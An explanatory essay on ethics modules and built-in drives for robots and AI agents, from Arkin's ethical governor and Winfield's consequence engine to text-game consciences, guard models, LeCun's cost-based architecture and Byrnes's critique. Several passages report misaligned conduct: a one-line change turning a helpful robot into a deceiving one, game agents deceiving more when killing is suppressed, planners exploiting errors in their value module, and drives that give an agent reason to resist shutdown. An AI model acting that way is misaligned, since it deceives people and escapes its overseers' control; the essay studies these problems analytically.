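In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology used the name "ethical governor" for a component that checks any lethal action a military robot proposes. They borrowed the term from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe limits. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the ethical governor as a separate module that holds the robot to the laws of war, the rules of engagement and a requirement of proportionality.

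The governor receives the proposed attack, data from the robot's sensors, an estimate of how certain the robot is about its target, and two sets of rules. The laws of war are stored in a long-term memory that is deliberately hard to change, and the rules for the current mission are stored in a short-term one. The governor first turns the sensor data into simple statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It blocks the attack if any rule prohibits it or if no rule requires it. If the attack passes both checks, the governor searches for the way to carry it out that would harm bystanders least, and blocks the attack if even that would harm them too much. After a veto, it reports the rule responsible to the robot's planner and its human operator.

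Arkin's team tested this in a simulation, with a drone whose controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. When the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another test, a convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor allowed an attack that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi, because the mission's settings permitted limited harm to civilians. The governor only applied the hard moral decision that people had made when they chose those settings.

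The design depends on the robot perceiving the situation correctly. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that fighters in many wars wear no uniform, so even people struggle to tell them from civilians, and asks how anyone could be sure a robot would get it right. If the sensors label a wedding party as a group of soldiers, the governor can apply every rule perfectly and still allow the attack. Arkin's team acknowledged that they were assuming accurate identification would become possible.

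Arkin hoped that governed robots would behave better than soldiers, who sometimes turn violent under the emotional stress of combat. This reasoning treats emotion as a threat to good conduct, although he also designed a form of artificial guilt for the same robots. The governor itself doesn't depend on either idea. A later version monitored conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, and used rules to decide when a robot should step in with a remark or a gesture.

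### A robot that simulates its next move

Arkin's governor can veto a bad action, but it cannot detect that someone needs help. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted a robot that could. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) describes a "consequence engine" that simulates how each of the robot's possible next moves would affect the robot and any person nearby. If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move that keeps the person safest.

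Winfield's team tested the engine with a second robot that stood in for a person walking toward a hole. The ethical robot left its own route and intercepted the other one every time. Then they added a third robot, also moving toward the hole, so that the ethical robot would usually have time to save only one. In 33 runs, it saved one 16 times, both three times and neither 14 times. The videos showed that in those 14 runs it had time to save at least one, but it started toward one, detected the other and changed course.

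Winfield had left out a rule about whom to save, partly because he thought ethicists should write it. But any rule would have worked, even a coin toss, as long as the robot stuck to the result. The robot failed morally because it couldn't commit to a plan, an ability people normally count as part of deliberation.

One advantage of a consequence engine is that researchers can prove things about it. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) gives an example of a property they can check: if the robot chooses an action that drops it into the hole, then every alternative would have put a person or the robot in the hole, or made the person collide with something. Such a proof covers the engine's choice based on its predictions, but the predictions could still be wrong, and so could the order of priorities someone gave it.

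In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) turned the engine into an "Ethical Layer" that could sit on top of an ordinary robot controller. To simulate an action, the layer needs models of the controller, the surroundings and the person. They expected the model of the person to be the hardest to build, since it might have to predict her feelings as well as where she would walk.

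Later work expanded the layer again. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues point out in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that a layer that only judges proposals can't rescue anyone if the controller never proposes a rescue. If a robot is fetching a drink, its controller will propose different routes to the fridge, not a rescue. Earlier work had avoided this problem by making the controller propose every possible move. That was practical only in a small arena divided into squares, and it required changing the controller, which the layer was supposed to leave alone.

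Bremner and colleagues therefore gave the layer its own planner. If none of the controller's suggestions would keep the person away from danger, the planner finds points where the robot could intercept her. They also added an "ethical black box", which records the layer's predictions and the reasons for its choices. The ethics module now contained a simulator, a planner and a decision procedure, which together are much of what a robot needs to act at all.

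### Changing one line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how little of such a layer is specifically ethical. They set up a game in which a robot knew which of two buttons would win a reward and a second robot, again playing a person, did not. The first robot could do nothing, go to either button, or point at either button. About once a second, its ethical layer predicted where both players would end up after each of these five actions, and gave each player's position a value:

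value = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

Here d is the player's final distance from the wrong button. Suppose the buttons are one meter apart and the person is walking toward the wrong one. If the robot does nothing, the person's d will be 0 and the value will be 0.08. If the robot points to the right button, the person will change direction, so d will be 1 and the value will be almost exactly 1. The robot therefore chooses to point, since that has the higher value.

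One line of the program determines whose value counts. By changing it, Vanderelst and Winfield made three different robots.

| Robot | What it maximizes | If the person heads for the wrong button | If the person heads for the right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The person's value | Points to the right one | Does nothing |
| Competitive | Its own value | Takes the right one itself | Takes the right one itself |
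| Aggressive | Minus the person's value | Does nothing | Points to the wrong one |

This is a clear case of interventional separation, because the change reversed the robot's goal without altering what it knew about the game or the person. It also resembles Hume's division between reason and the passions, implemented in software. Researchers who tried to remove a bad disposition from a language model found it much harder, because they had no such line of code to edit.

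But the separable part is only one line long, and it is useless without the rest. Predicting that a person will follow a pointing arm is as useful for swindling them as for helping them. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that building ethical robots makes unethical ones easier to build. They considered making each robot check its ethical rules against a secure server before it could operate, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer. They argued that law and regulation should prevent misuse.

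### A conscience for text adventures

In the robot experiments, the bad outcomes were specified in advance. In a more complex environment, the module has to recognize harm as it comes up. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) studied this in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, using 25 text adventures from the 1980s, in which the player types commands such as "open the door". Annotators spent six months going through the games' source code and marking what was morally good or bad, with a severity from 1 to 3. The games' scores are a poor guide to morality, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert players' walkthroughs were immoral.

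The agent learned a value Q for each action from the points it earned. Hendrycks and colleagues then added an "artificial conscience", a separate language model trained on people's judgments about short everyday situations, which scored each action for immorality. The agent chose by a corrected value:

Q′(action) = Q(action) − λ × H

H is 1 if the immorality score is above a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. The choice below is a made-up example with a threshold of 0.5.

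| Action | Q | Immorality score | Q′ if λ = 10 | Q′ if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the lantern | 6 | 0.9 | −4 | 5 |
| Ask for the lantern | 4 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |

The agent asks for the lantern when the penalty is 10 but steals it when the penalty is 1, because stealing is then worth the penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues used 10, which in practice banned whatever the classifier flagged.

| Player | Immorality per game session | Share of available points |
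|---|---|---|
| Agent without a conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Agent with the conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Agent with a perfect judge | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

Immorality fell by 39%, and the agent lost almost no points. (The paper's text gives the fall as 64%, which doesn't match its table.) The agent with a perfect judge used the game's own annotations instead of the classifier, so the classifier's mistakes account for most of the gap between 1.90 and 0.13. The classifier answered only 63.4% of the questions correctly on a hard test of everyday morality. It also received only the command, turned into a sentence such as "I take the lantern." That sentence could describe stealing the lantern from its sleeping owner or picking it up while exploring an abandoned mine.

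The small drop in score is not very reassuring, because none of these agents earned even 4% of the points, which left little progress for the conscience to block. Because the experts finished the games, they took far more actions that counted as immoral. An agent that could play as well as they did would have faced the conflict between points and morals much more often.

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023, was a harder test of the idea. It has 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of actions, with labels for harms such as deception and killing, and for gaining power over others. The conscience used the same kind of formula, but its classifiers scored each action for power-seeking and harm to others' welfare as well as immorality. According to *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024), the agent with a conscience behaved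 better than the one without in ten of the 13 moral categories, and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of agent again on ten of the games. They also tried leaving a trained agent unchanged and mixing a classifier's preferences into its choices. For example, if the agent would choose a killing 90% of the time and the classifier would choose it 10% of the time, weighting them equally gives a probability of 50%.

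| Agent | Share of available points | Ethical violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7% | 162 |
| Trained with the conscience | 27.7% | 106 |
| Points agent, classifier given half the weight | 15.6% | 100 |
| Classifier chooses alone | 11.9% | 95 |

The conscience removed about a third of the violations for a 7% loss of points, which is a good bargain. But it left the agent slightly worse behaved than one that chose at random. Pushing harder brought violations down only a little further and cost nearly everything the agent had learned about winning. (The last two rows average over agents that were each steered away from a single kind of violation. Those agents cut their own target by more, and killing fell to about half its random level.)

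False alarms may explain part of that loss. The classifiers were right about 89% of the time on average and caught about 90% of violations, but some violations are rare. The labeled choices include about 100 killings and nearly 20,000 choices without one, so a classifier with those average figures would catch about 90 killings and wrongly flag more than 2,000 other choices.

Suppressing one harm could also encourage another. When agents killed less, they tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in these games. That could be why the original agent became more deceptive, although Mujtaba's version of it became less so. The method also works in reverse, as the ethical layer did. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the classifiers and applied them to agents trained with a conscience, the agents committed more violations, and their killing and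 deception rose nearly to the level of the agent trained only for points.

### Judges, guards and superegos

These systems are now mostly of historical interest, because the judge in a current design is usually a language model that can read the whole situation. Some judge models are used only during training, where they grade another model's answers, as in deliberative alignment. Once a system is in use, a guard model reads each request, planned action or reply, and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Both judge and guard models let some harmful actions through and block some harmless ones.

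*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard agent, the "superego", whose rules the user can choose. The user picks one or more "constitutions", such as one for vegans or one based on Jewish dietary law, and sets how strictly each applies, from 1 to 5. The superego checks the main agent's plan against these constitutions and a minimum standard that applies to everyone. It can block the plan, revise it or consult the user. If the user asks the main agent to organize a dinner, for example, the superego might change the menu.

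Watson and colleagues report that the superego reduced a measure of harmful output by up to 98.3%, and that with Claude Sonnet 4 the system refused every request in a set of harmful tasks. A program that refused everything would also score perfectly on that set, so this result is informative only alongside the system's refusal rate for harmless requests.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called GRACE, in which a Moral Module decides which types of action are permissible before the agent chooses anything. The module uses explicit logic about reasons, so that people can read its argument. The agent, which may be a language model, then picks the permitted action that best serves its goal, and a Guard blocks any action outside the permitted types. In the paper's example, a patient says something worrying to an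 AI therapist. The Moral Module might conclude that the risk of self-harm outweighs the usual reasons for keeping quiet, and require the agent to assess that risk.

People can also correct GRACE one case at a time. An adviser, either a person or a committee, tells the Moral Module that an action was wrong, gives the reason, and says what type of action the agent should have taken instead. The module then applies that reason to similar cases. Jahn and colleagues present the therapist as an illustration. They have proof-of-concept versions for a language model and for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, so the design is still some way from a tested product.

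Engineers are also still building governors for robots. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes one for robot arms that combines a learned estimate of risk with a check against written rules. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) objects that governors judge one action or short plan at a time, and proposes keeping a running total of how far the system has strayed from acceptable behavior. Suppose a care robot is allowed to be up to 5 points too rough in any one movement. Ten movements that are each 2 points too rough would all pass a check on single movements, but the total of 20 would show that something was wrong.

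Some designs divide the ethical check among several components. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system modeled on constitutional government. Executive models propose answers, a legislative component called DIKE sets the ethical rules, and a judicial one called ERIS argues against the result from other points of view. *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment* (2025) adds a model of emotion to a similar three-branch design. The emotion model draws on theories of basic emotions and arranges emotions along scales from negative to positive.

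### How much a judge has to understand

The main objection to all of these modules is that they need to understand a situation about as well as the agent they are judging. Whether an action is wrong depends on what is going on and what will happen next. For example, pulling a blanket over someone's face may be a prank, a murder or part of a magic show. The module has to get this knowledge from somewhere, and most of it is knowledge the agent also needs in order to act.

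This leaves a designer with two unattractive options. The module can get its information about the situation from the rest of the system, as Arkin's governor did, but then it inherits the system's mistakes. Or it can assess the situation itself, as Bremner's ethical layer did, but then it becomes something like a second agent. Neither design adds ethics to a finished machine as an independent part.

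Jahn and colleagues call this difficulty the interface challenge. They borrow an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which one movement can be described as moving a finger, pulling a trigger or committing murder. Moral reasons apply to descriptions like the last one, but a machine carries out something more like the first. Even if the Moral Module proves that the AI therapist must assess the risk of self-harm, another component has to determine whether the sentence the agent is about to send would do that, and GRACE leaves open how its Guard should work. Anyone can inspect the Moral Module's logic, but applying it depends on the other component's judgment, which may be much harder to inspect.

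The objection applies less to narrow rules. Enforcing a rule against firing within a certain distance of a hospital requires an accurate map, but no understanding of why hospitals matter. A detector can be simple when its target is easy to detect, as smoke is for a smoke alarm. Recognizing a bad plan can also be easier than making a good one, since someone who couldn't design a bridge can still see that it doesn't reach the other side. But nobody has a simple detector for cruelty, unfairness or exploitation, which are much of what people hope an ethics module would prevent.

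### Courts, auditors and separate boxes

Defenders of separate modules can accept all of this. An auditor needs to understand accounts about as well as the finance director who prepared them. Audits are still useful because a second person with different interests may notice what the first missed or hid, the audit leaves a record, and a company can replace a bad auditor without having to close. Courts are separate from governments for similar reasons. This defense doesn't depend on how the brain works, so it would hold even if emotion and reason were inseparable in people.

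In 2017, Vanderelst and Winfield argued for a separate ethics layer because it can catch a bad action at the last moment and because people can inspect and verify it without understanding the rest of the system. They preferred it even though they thought that people most likely make ethical decisions with the same machinery as other decisions, and that an engineer could in principle spread ethics through the whole controller too.

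An agent and its judge can be separate modules and still make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes something harmful in one task out of 100, and its judge misses one harmful plan in ten. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, one task in 1,000 will end in harm. But if the judge is a copy of the agent and shares its blind spots, it might miss nine harmful plans in ten. Then nine tasks in 1,000 will end in harm, compared with ten if there were no judge.

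A module that is easy to replace is also easy to misuse. Watson's users can quickly swap one constitution for another, and Mujtaba's classifiers don't require retraining the agent. But Vanderelst and Winfield made a helpful robot cheat by changing one line of code. An institution deals with this risk by controlling who may make changes, as Arkin did for the long-term rules in his governor.

*Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* claims another benefit of separation, that it keeps ethical constraints from making the system worse at its task. This is half right. A model can't lose knowledge the way the warmth-trained models seemed to if nobody changes its weights. But the agent still earns less when a judge forbids the most profitable action, as the MACHIAVELLI scores show.

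Most of these designs rest on institutional reasons, whatever their names suggest.

| Design | Main reason for a separate judge | What it assumes about minds |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | A second check before lethal force | Nothing |
| Ethical layer | Last-minute safety, inspection and proof | That people probably have no such layer |
| Artificial conscience | The game's rewards ignore morality | Little beyond the name |
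| Superego agent | It fits existing models, and users can choose its rules | A loose analogy with Freud and with brain regions |
| GRACE | People can read, dispute and verify the reasoning | That moral and practical reasoning are different processes |
| Three branches | Checks and balances | In one version, that emotions lie on basic scales |

Of these modules, the superego agent uses the two-part picture most. Watson and colleagues compare the main agent's raw drives to Freud's id and to impulses from the amygdala. They compare the superego to the vmPFC, which they describe as a moderating force, and cite Greene's work on moral judgment to support this. The comparison fits the brain poorly, because the vmPFC also tracks how much someone wants a snack and the amygdala helps assign positive value. But Watson and colleagues call the analogy loose, and the software doesn't depend on it.

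The evidence is a bigger problem for GRACE, because its design follows from a claim about reasoning. Jahn and colleagues say that moral and practical reasoning are arguably hard to combine in one procedure, so the Moral Module first rules options out and the agent then pursues its goal among those that remain. The people in Hutcherson's study seemed to weigh harm and benefit together, so a large enough benefit could change their verdict. In GRACE, a benefit counts against a prohibition only if someone has given the Moral Module a reason that mentions it. This might seem rigid in a person, but many people would prefer it in an armed robot or an AI therapist.

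## Building a drive or a feeling into an agent

A component that judges plans can reject them, but something else has to give the agent a reason to plan. Some designers therefore build in a motive, such as hunger or concern for people, or an emotion, such as guilt. These additions can divide an agent in two ways, and a design can use either without the other. One is to separate a source of value from reasoning. A chess program does this by keeping the rule that checkmate wins apart from its search for good moves, although the rule isn't a feeling. The other is to separate feeling from thinking, which would mean having a separate part for states like fear that change what an agent notices and is ready to do.

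### A planner that minimizes discomfort

The best-known design with a built-in source of value comes from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the design's six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts how it will change, and an actor proposes sequences of actions. A short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for each task.

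The remaining module, the cost module, measures the agent's discomfort in any state of the world as a single number. One part, the intrinsic cost, scores immediate discomfort, such as when the agent is damaged or breaks a hard-coded rule. The designers fix this part, and training can't change it. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs. It works like a value function with the sign reversed.

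To choose what to do, the actor tries out action sequences in the world model and looks for the one with the lowest total:

cost of a plan = intrinsic costs of the predicted states + critic's estimate of what follows

The total also includes costs specific to the task. The agent carries out only the first action of the best plan, then plans again. The modules' design lets the actor calculate how a small change to an action would change the total, so it can improve a plan gradually instead of testing every possible one.

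Suppose a robot has to carry a kitchen knife to a table while a child plays nearby. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Energy | Blade near a person | Critic's estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight past the child | 2 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Go around the sofa | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wait at the counter | 0 | 0 | 7 (errand still to do) | 7 |

The robot goes around the sofa. But if the world model wrongly predicts that the child will leave, the first plan has a cost of only 2 and the robot walks straight ahead with the knife, although its values haven't changed.

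On paper, this design separates a source of value from reasoning about as cleanly as possible, but it doesn't separate feeling from thinking. LeCun expects such machines to have the equivalent of emotions, and suggests that pain and pleasure would come from the intrinsic cost, while fear and elation would come from the critic's predictions of what is ahead. A robot's fear of the child's approach, for example, would depend on its world model predicting that approach.

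LeCun also compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, but this comparison seems wrong. The rat's amygdala learns that a tone predicts a shock. In LeCun's design, the critic learns such predictions, while the intrinsic cost never learns.

### Guardrails and loopholes

LeCun (2023) presented the design at MIT as "objective-driven AI". Some of the objectives describe the task, and others, called guardrails, are fixed and meant to keep the agent safe. In a 2025 post, LeCun gave empathy and subservience to humans as examples, along with many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*).

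A guardrail acts earlier than a judge. The robot with the knife counts the danger against a route while it is planning, instead of proposing the route and waiting for a veto. But a guardrail written as a penalty only discourages the dangerous route and doesn't forbid it. If something blocked the way around the sofa and the critic gave waiting a penalty of 15, the robot would walk past the child, because the penalty for that route is only 12.

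The simple rules also look much more feasible than the general ones. A robot can measure the distance between its arm and a person, but empathy has no comparable measurement. A subservient robot would need a way to decide which human to obey when two disagree.

LeCun has not become more worried since. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* reports his view that intelligence alone won't make machines want to dominate, and that designers could build an unbreachable guardrail into the objective. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he says people will still tell AI systems what to work on, even when the systems are better researchers. Forlini (2026) reports his view under the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Later that month, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), he said that recent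 security incidents involving AI agents had exposed flaws in existing protections, and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risks.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks LeCun's architecture leaves out the hardest part, which is what to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests hunger, pain and curiosity, among other things. Byrnes points out that each could set a capable agent against the people in charge of it. A robot built to avoid a low battery has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, whatever its other goals.

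The social drives have a different problem. LeCun suggests that seeing joy in nearby people could lower the robot's cost. Someone might implement this by training a network on labeled video to recognize joyful people, then freezing it. Any such network makes mistakes, and a planner that searches for the best score will tend to find those mistakes. Byrnes imagines an agent that discovers it enjoys films of happy people, begins making its own, and ends up with strange textures that score higher than any real person.

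A better planner makes this worse. Suppose the network wrongly gives a very high score to one plan in a million. A planner that considers 100 plans has a 0.01% chance of finding such a plan. One that considers 10 million is almost certain to find one, and it will pick that plan because of the error. Improving the reasoning part therefore makes the agent more likely to act on errors in the value part, even though nothing the agent learns can alter the value part.

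Freezing one module while its neighbors learn may also cause a problem. The intrinsic cost receives the state of the world in whatever internal code the perception module and world model use. If learning changes that code, the frozen cost may no longer respond to what its designers intended.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to LeCun's design that might solve the problems Byrnes raised. Byrnes doesn't think they are insoluble, because human brains somehow produce some kindness. He has guessed that the relevant human drives would fill hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of simplified code, but he says nobody knows what those lines are. The robot in Vanderelst and Winfield's game needed only one line, in a world with two buttons.

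### The learning brain and the steering brain

Byrnes's criticism comes from his theory of the brain, which he set out in a series of essays in 2022. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the striatum, and makes up about 96% of the human brain by volume. He thinks it starts life with no useful knowledge of the world, much like an untrained network. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes largely specify its circuits. It detects things like pain and sweetness, triggers innate reactions, and sends the rest of the brain signals about what is worth pursuing.

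The two subsystems have to communicate, because nothing in the hypothalamus could have an inborn response to chemistry exams. Byrnes proposes that parts of the Learning Subsystem, including the amygdala, learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. A child who burns her hand on a stove learns to predict pain when she sees the stove, and later when she only thinks about touching it. The Steering Subsystem receives this prediction and can then react to a thought it cannot interpret.

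Byrnes's model separates a source of value from a system that learns and plans. Unlike the triune brain, it doesn't assign base and honorable motives to different parts. Take a nurse who is hungry at the end of her shift and stays to comfort a frightened patient. In the popular picture, her hunger comes from a primitive brain and her kindness from a higher one. On Byrnes's account, her wish to eat and her wish to comfort the patient both depend on innate drives in the Steering Subsystem, some of them social. The Learning Subsystem works out how to satisfy either wish, and a selfish plan can be as clever as a generous one. The model doesn't separate feeling from thinking either, since her worry about the patient takes both subsystems.

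The boundary between the Learning and Steering Subsystems is less clear than this. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals owe much of their ability to wiring specified by the genome, and that learning from scratch gets too much credit. Byrnes can answer that much of this wiring is in the Steering Subsystem, but researchers still dispute how much the cortex inherits. The hypothalamus also changes with experience. In 2017 Ryan Remedios, David Anderson and colleagues found that when socially inexperienced male mice encountered males and females, overlapping groups of hypothalamic cells became active. Distinct groups emerged as the mice gained experience. Byrnes allows for some learning like this, but the more he allows, the less learning distinguishes one subsystem from the other.

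The supposedly simple regions may also do more than steer. In the brain-wide recordings from mice turning a wheel, the strongest signals about the coming choice were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. These signals might be for movement, but Pessoa has argued that structures outside the cortex combine information to solve problems at close range.

These findings don't refute the weaker claim that some circuits specify what matters and others mostly learn how to get it. The hypothalamic cells that put Kunwar's mice in a defensive state, and made them learn to avoid a place, are a fairly good example of the first kind. But the findings do mean that an engineer who builds this division into an agent is copying a simplified version of the brain.

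### Hunger as a formula

The simplest drive to write down is the need to keep some quantity near a set point. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin turned this into a rule for reward. Let h be the animal's present level of, say, energy, and h* its set point:

D = |h* − h|

reward = D before the event − D after it

An event is rewarding to the extent that it brings the animal closer to the set point. Suppose a rat's set point is 100, its energy is 60, and a meal adds 30. The distance falls from 40 to 10, so the reward is 30. A second, identical meal raises the rat's energy from 90 to 120, so the distance grows from 10 to 20 and the reward is −10. When the animal has several needs, D combines the distances into one.

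The formula also prevents an agent from gaining reward by making itself hungry and then eating. An agent rewarded only for eating might exercise all day to make room for more food. Under this rule, a rat at its set point gets −30 for burning off 30 units and +30 for eating them back, for a total of zero. If the meal comes one step later and the discount factor is 0.9, the total is −30 + 27, or −3. Keramati and Gutkin proved a general version of this result for agents that discount the future.

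Someone could change the set point, which is a source of value, without changing the rat's knowledge of where the food is. The formula contains no feeling. If Barrett is right that pleasantness is a feature of how the brain regulates the body, something like D may contribute to it, but a thermostat also has a D, so a D alone is not evidence of feeling.

### Giving a robot something to lose

Giving an agent a need to maintain its own energy doesn't by itself make it useful to others. In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Damasio, proposed using such needs as a basis for artificial empathy. They argued that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognize people's emotions and respond in suitable words, which could produce something like a sociopath, who knows how a person feels but doesn't care. They suggested making the machine vulnerable by giving it a real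 or simulated body that it must keep in good condition. It would also learn to relate other people's states to its own.

Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, who co-wrote that proposal, tried a small version in 2024. They trained pairs of simulated agents that each had to maintain an internal state. In one condition, an agent could observe its partner's state. In another, the partner's state directly affected its own. Helpful behavior appeared only when the states were directly connected.

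For example, suppose a robot is 5 units of charge below its set point, its partner is 40 below, and the robot has a 20-unit battery pack. Using the pack itself would give the robot a reward of 5, since charging stops at the set point. Giving the pack away would bring no reward, however well the robot can read its partner's gauge. But if half of the partner's shortfall counts as the robot's own, giving the pack away reduces that half from 20 to 10. This gives a reward of 10, so the robot gives the pack to its partner.

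The experiment separates knowing about another's need from having a reason to meet it, which is Hume's distinction, but only in very simple worlds where the programmers built in the concern by hand. A robot among people would have to infer their distress from what it saw, and could then relieve its own discomfort by looking away. Vulnerability also gives an agent a reason to resist being switched off, because it has something to lose. Byrnes makes the same complaint about hunger and pain. Zare wanted artificial systems to have something at stake before crediting them with character. These designs would meet that condition, but these problems might make a developer hesitate to build them.

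### Mothers, babies and machines

Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award and Nobel Prize winner, made the most widely reported proposal of this kind in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that AI will in time become power-hungry enough to threaten people, so companies should give it "maternal instincts". His one working example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. The commentary site illuminem quotes him as telling CNN, "if it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me". He admitted that he didn't know how to give AI such instincts technically.

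LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own idea, and described parental instinct as one of the drives that evolution had hard-wired. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with the framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, preferred to aim for collaboration between people and AI.

Biology gives Hinton's analogy some support. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues studied a group of cells in the mouse hypothalamus. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, but when the researchers activated these cells with light, the males stopped attacking and groomed the pups. Destroying the cells impaired parental behavior in both sexes. A small intervention can therefore switch on care in an animal that already knows how to find, approach and handle a pup. This is good evidence of interventional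 separation for one drive, in a brain that supplies everything else the drive needs.

Li's reply points to a weakness in the analogy. A mother cares about her baby but doesn't obey it, and she decides when it goes to bed. If LeCun's robot had both empathy and subservience as guardrails, the two would conflict whenever someone ordered something harmful to themselves. Hinton's proposal keeps the care and gives up most of the obedience, which would be a strange arrangement for adults even if it worked.

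### Guilt that locks up the weapons

Arkin's ethical governor could block an attack, but it could not respond when an attack did more harm than predicted. In 2009 he and Patrick Ulam added a variable called guilt. Before firing, the robot estimates the harm to civilians and their property. Afterward it compares this estimate with the harm its sensors or operators report, and guilt rises if the reported harm is greater. The robot's weapons are grouped by destructive power, and it loses the use of a group once guilt passes that group's threshold.

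Suppose the robot loses the use of its missiles when its guilt reaches 30, and of all its other weapons at 70. It predicts that a strike will cause no civilian casualties, but the strike causes two, and its guilt rises from 0 to 40. It can still use its guns. If the next attack adds another 35, it can't fire at all. Guilt never falls during a mission, so these restrictions last for the rest of it.

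Arkin and Ulam based the variable on a psychological model of guilt, and it restrains the robot's behavior in proportion to past harm. But a guilty person usually also dreads doing the same thing again, and may try to make amends. The robot's planner doesn't predict its guilt or search for actions that would keep it low, so guilt isn't a source of value for the robot. It doesn't change the robot's perception or reasoning either. Renaming the variable "excess damage" wouldn't change the robot's behavior. The variable is a sensible safety device, like the running total proposed for the rough care robot, and its usefulness depends on accurate damage reports rather than on any theory of emotion.

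### An agent that gets a report on its own mood

Many other designs do let an emotional state influence reasoning. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 298 studies, describes a common arrangement. The agent first appraises an event, for example by working out whether it helps or hinders the agent's goals. The appraisal produces an internal emotional state, which then alters learning, inference and decisions. Emotion is less separate from reasoning in this arrangement than its own box in a diagram would suggest, because appraising an event is a form of reasoning.

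Lin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion2Skill*, used emotion representations that a language model already had. Their agents have a library of written procedures, or skills, such as how to rephrase a failed search, and must pick one before each step. The researchers wanted to know whether information about the model's own emotional state would help the agent choose.

They found directions for 27 emotions in two Qwen3 models, using much the same method as Sofroniew and colleagues, with 100 stories for each emotion. At every step, they measured how active each direction was just before the model answered. A small separate network turned the 27 numbers into one of 12 short descriptions, such as confusion and a warning that the current strategy may fail, along with a confidence score. If the score was at least 0.3, they added the description to the prompt as text. The model then read the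 full prompt and chose a skill. They also used sudden shifts in the readings to find places where a skill had gone wrong, and had the model rewrite that skill.

In one household task, an agent had to heat a mug in a microwave. An ordinary agent tried to do this at once and failed because the door was closed. The agent with the emotion reading was told it was nervous, examined the microwave, opened it and succeeded.

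The table gives success rates for the smaller model on a simulated shopping site and on text-based household tasks.

| System | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion2Skill | 33.3% | 53.1% |
| Best rival overall (Trace2Skill) | 30.2% | 47.4% |
| Emotion2Skill with a confidence threshold of 0.9 | 20.0% | 41.4% |
| Readings taken from general patterns of activity | 20.3% | 32.8% |
| Emotion readings shuffled between situations | 7.8% | 24.2% |

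The larger model also outscored the same rival, by 4.2 points on shopping and 4.9 on household tasks. Shuffling hurt performance more than the threshold of 0.9, which suppresses almost all the readings. The agent was evidently using the descriptions, since wrong ones misled it.

It is harder to say how much the right emotion readings help. A rival system with the same skill library but no emotion readings scored 27.1% on shopping, well above the nearly silenced version, so that version may be too weak a baseline. Performance also fell by several points when the threshold was moved to 0.1 or 0.6. The most dramatic figure, a rise from 9.6% to 57.8% on heating tasks, compares the full system with a model that had no skills, and the rival with the same skills reached 48.9%.

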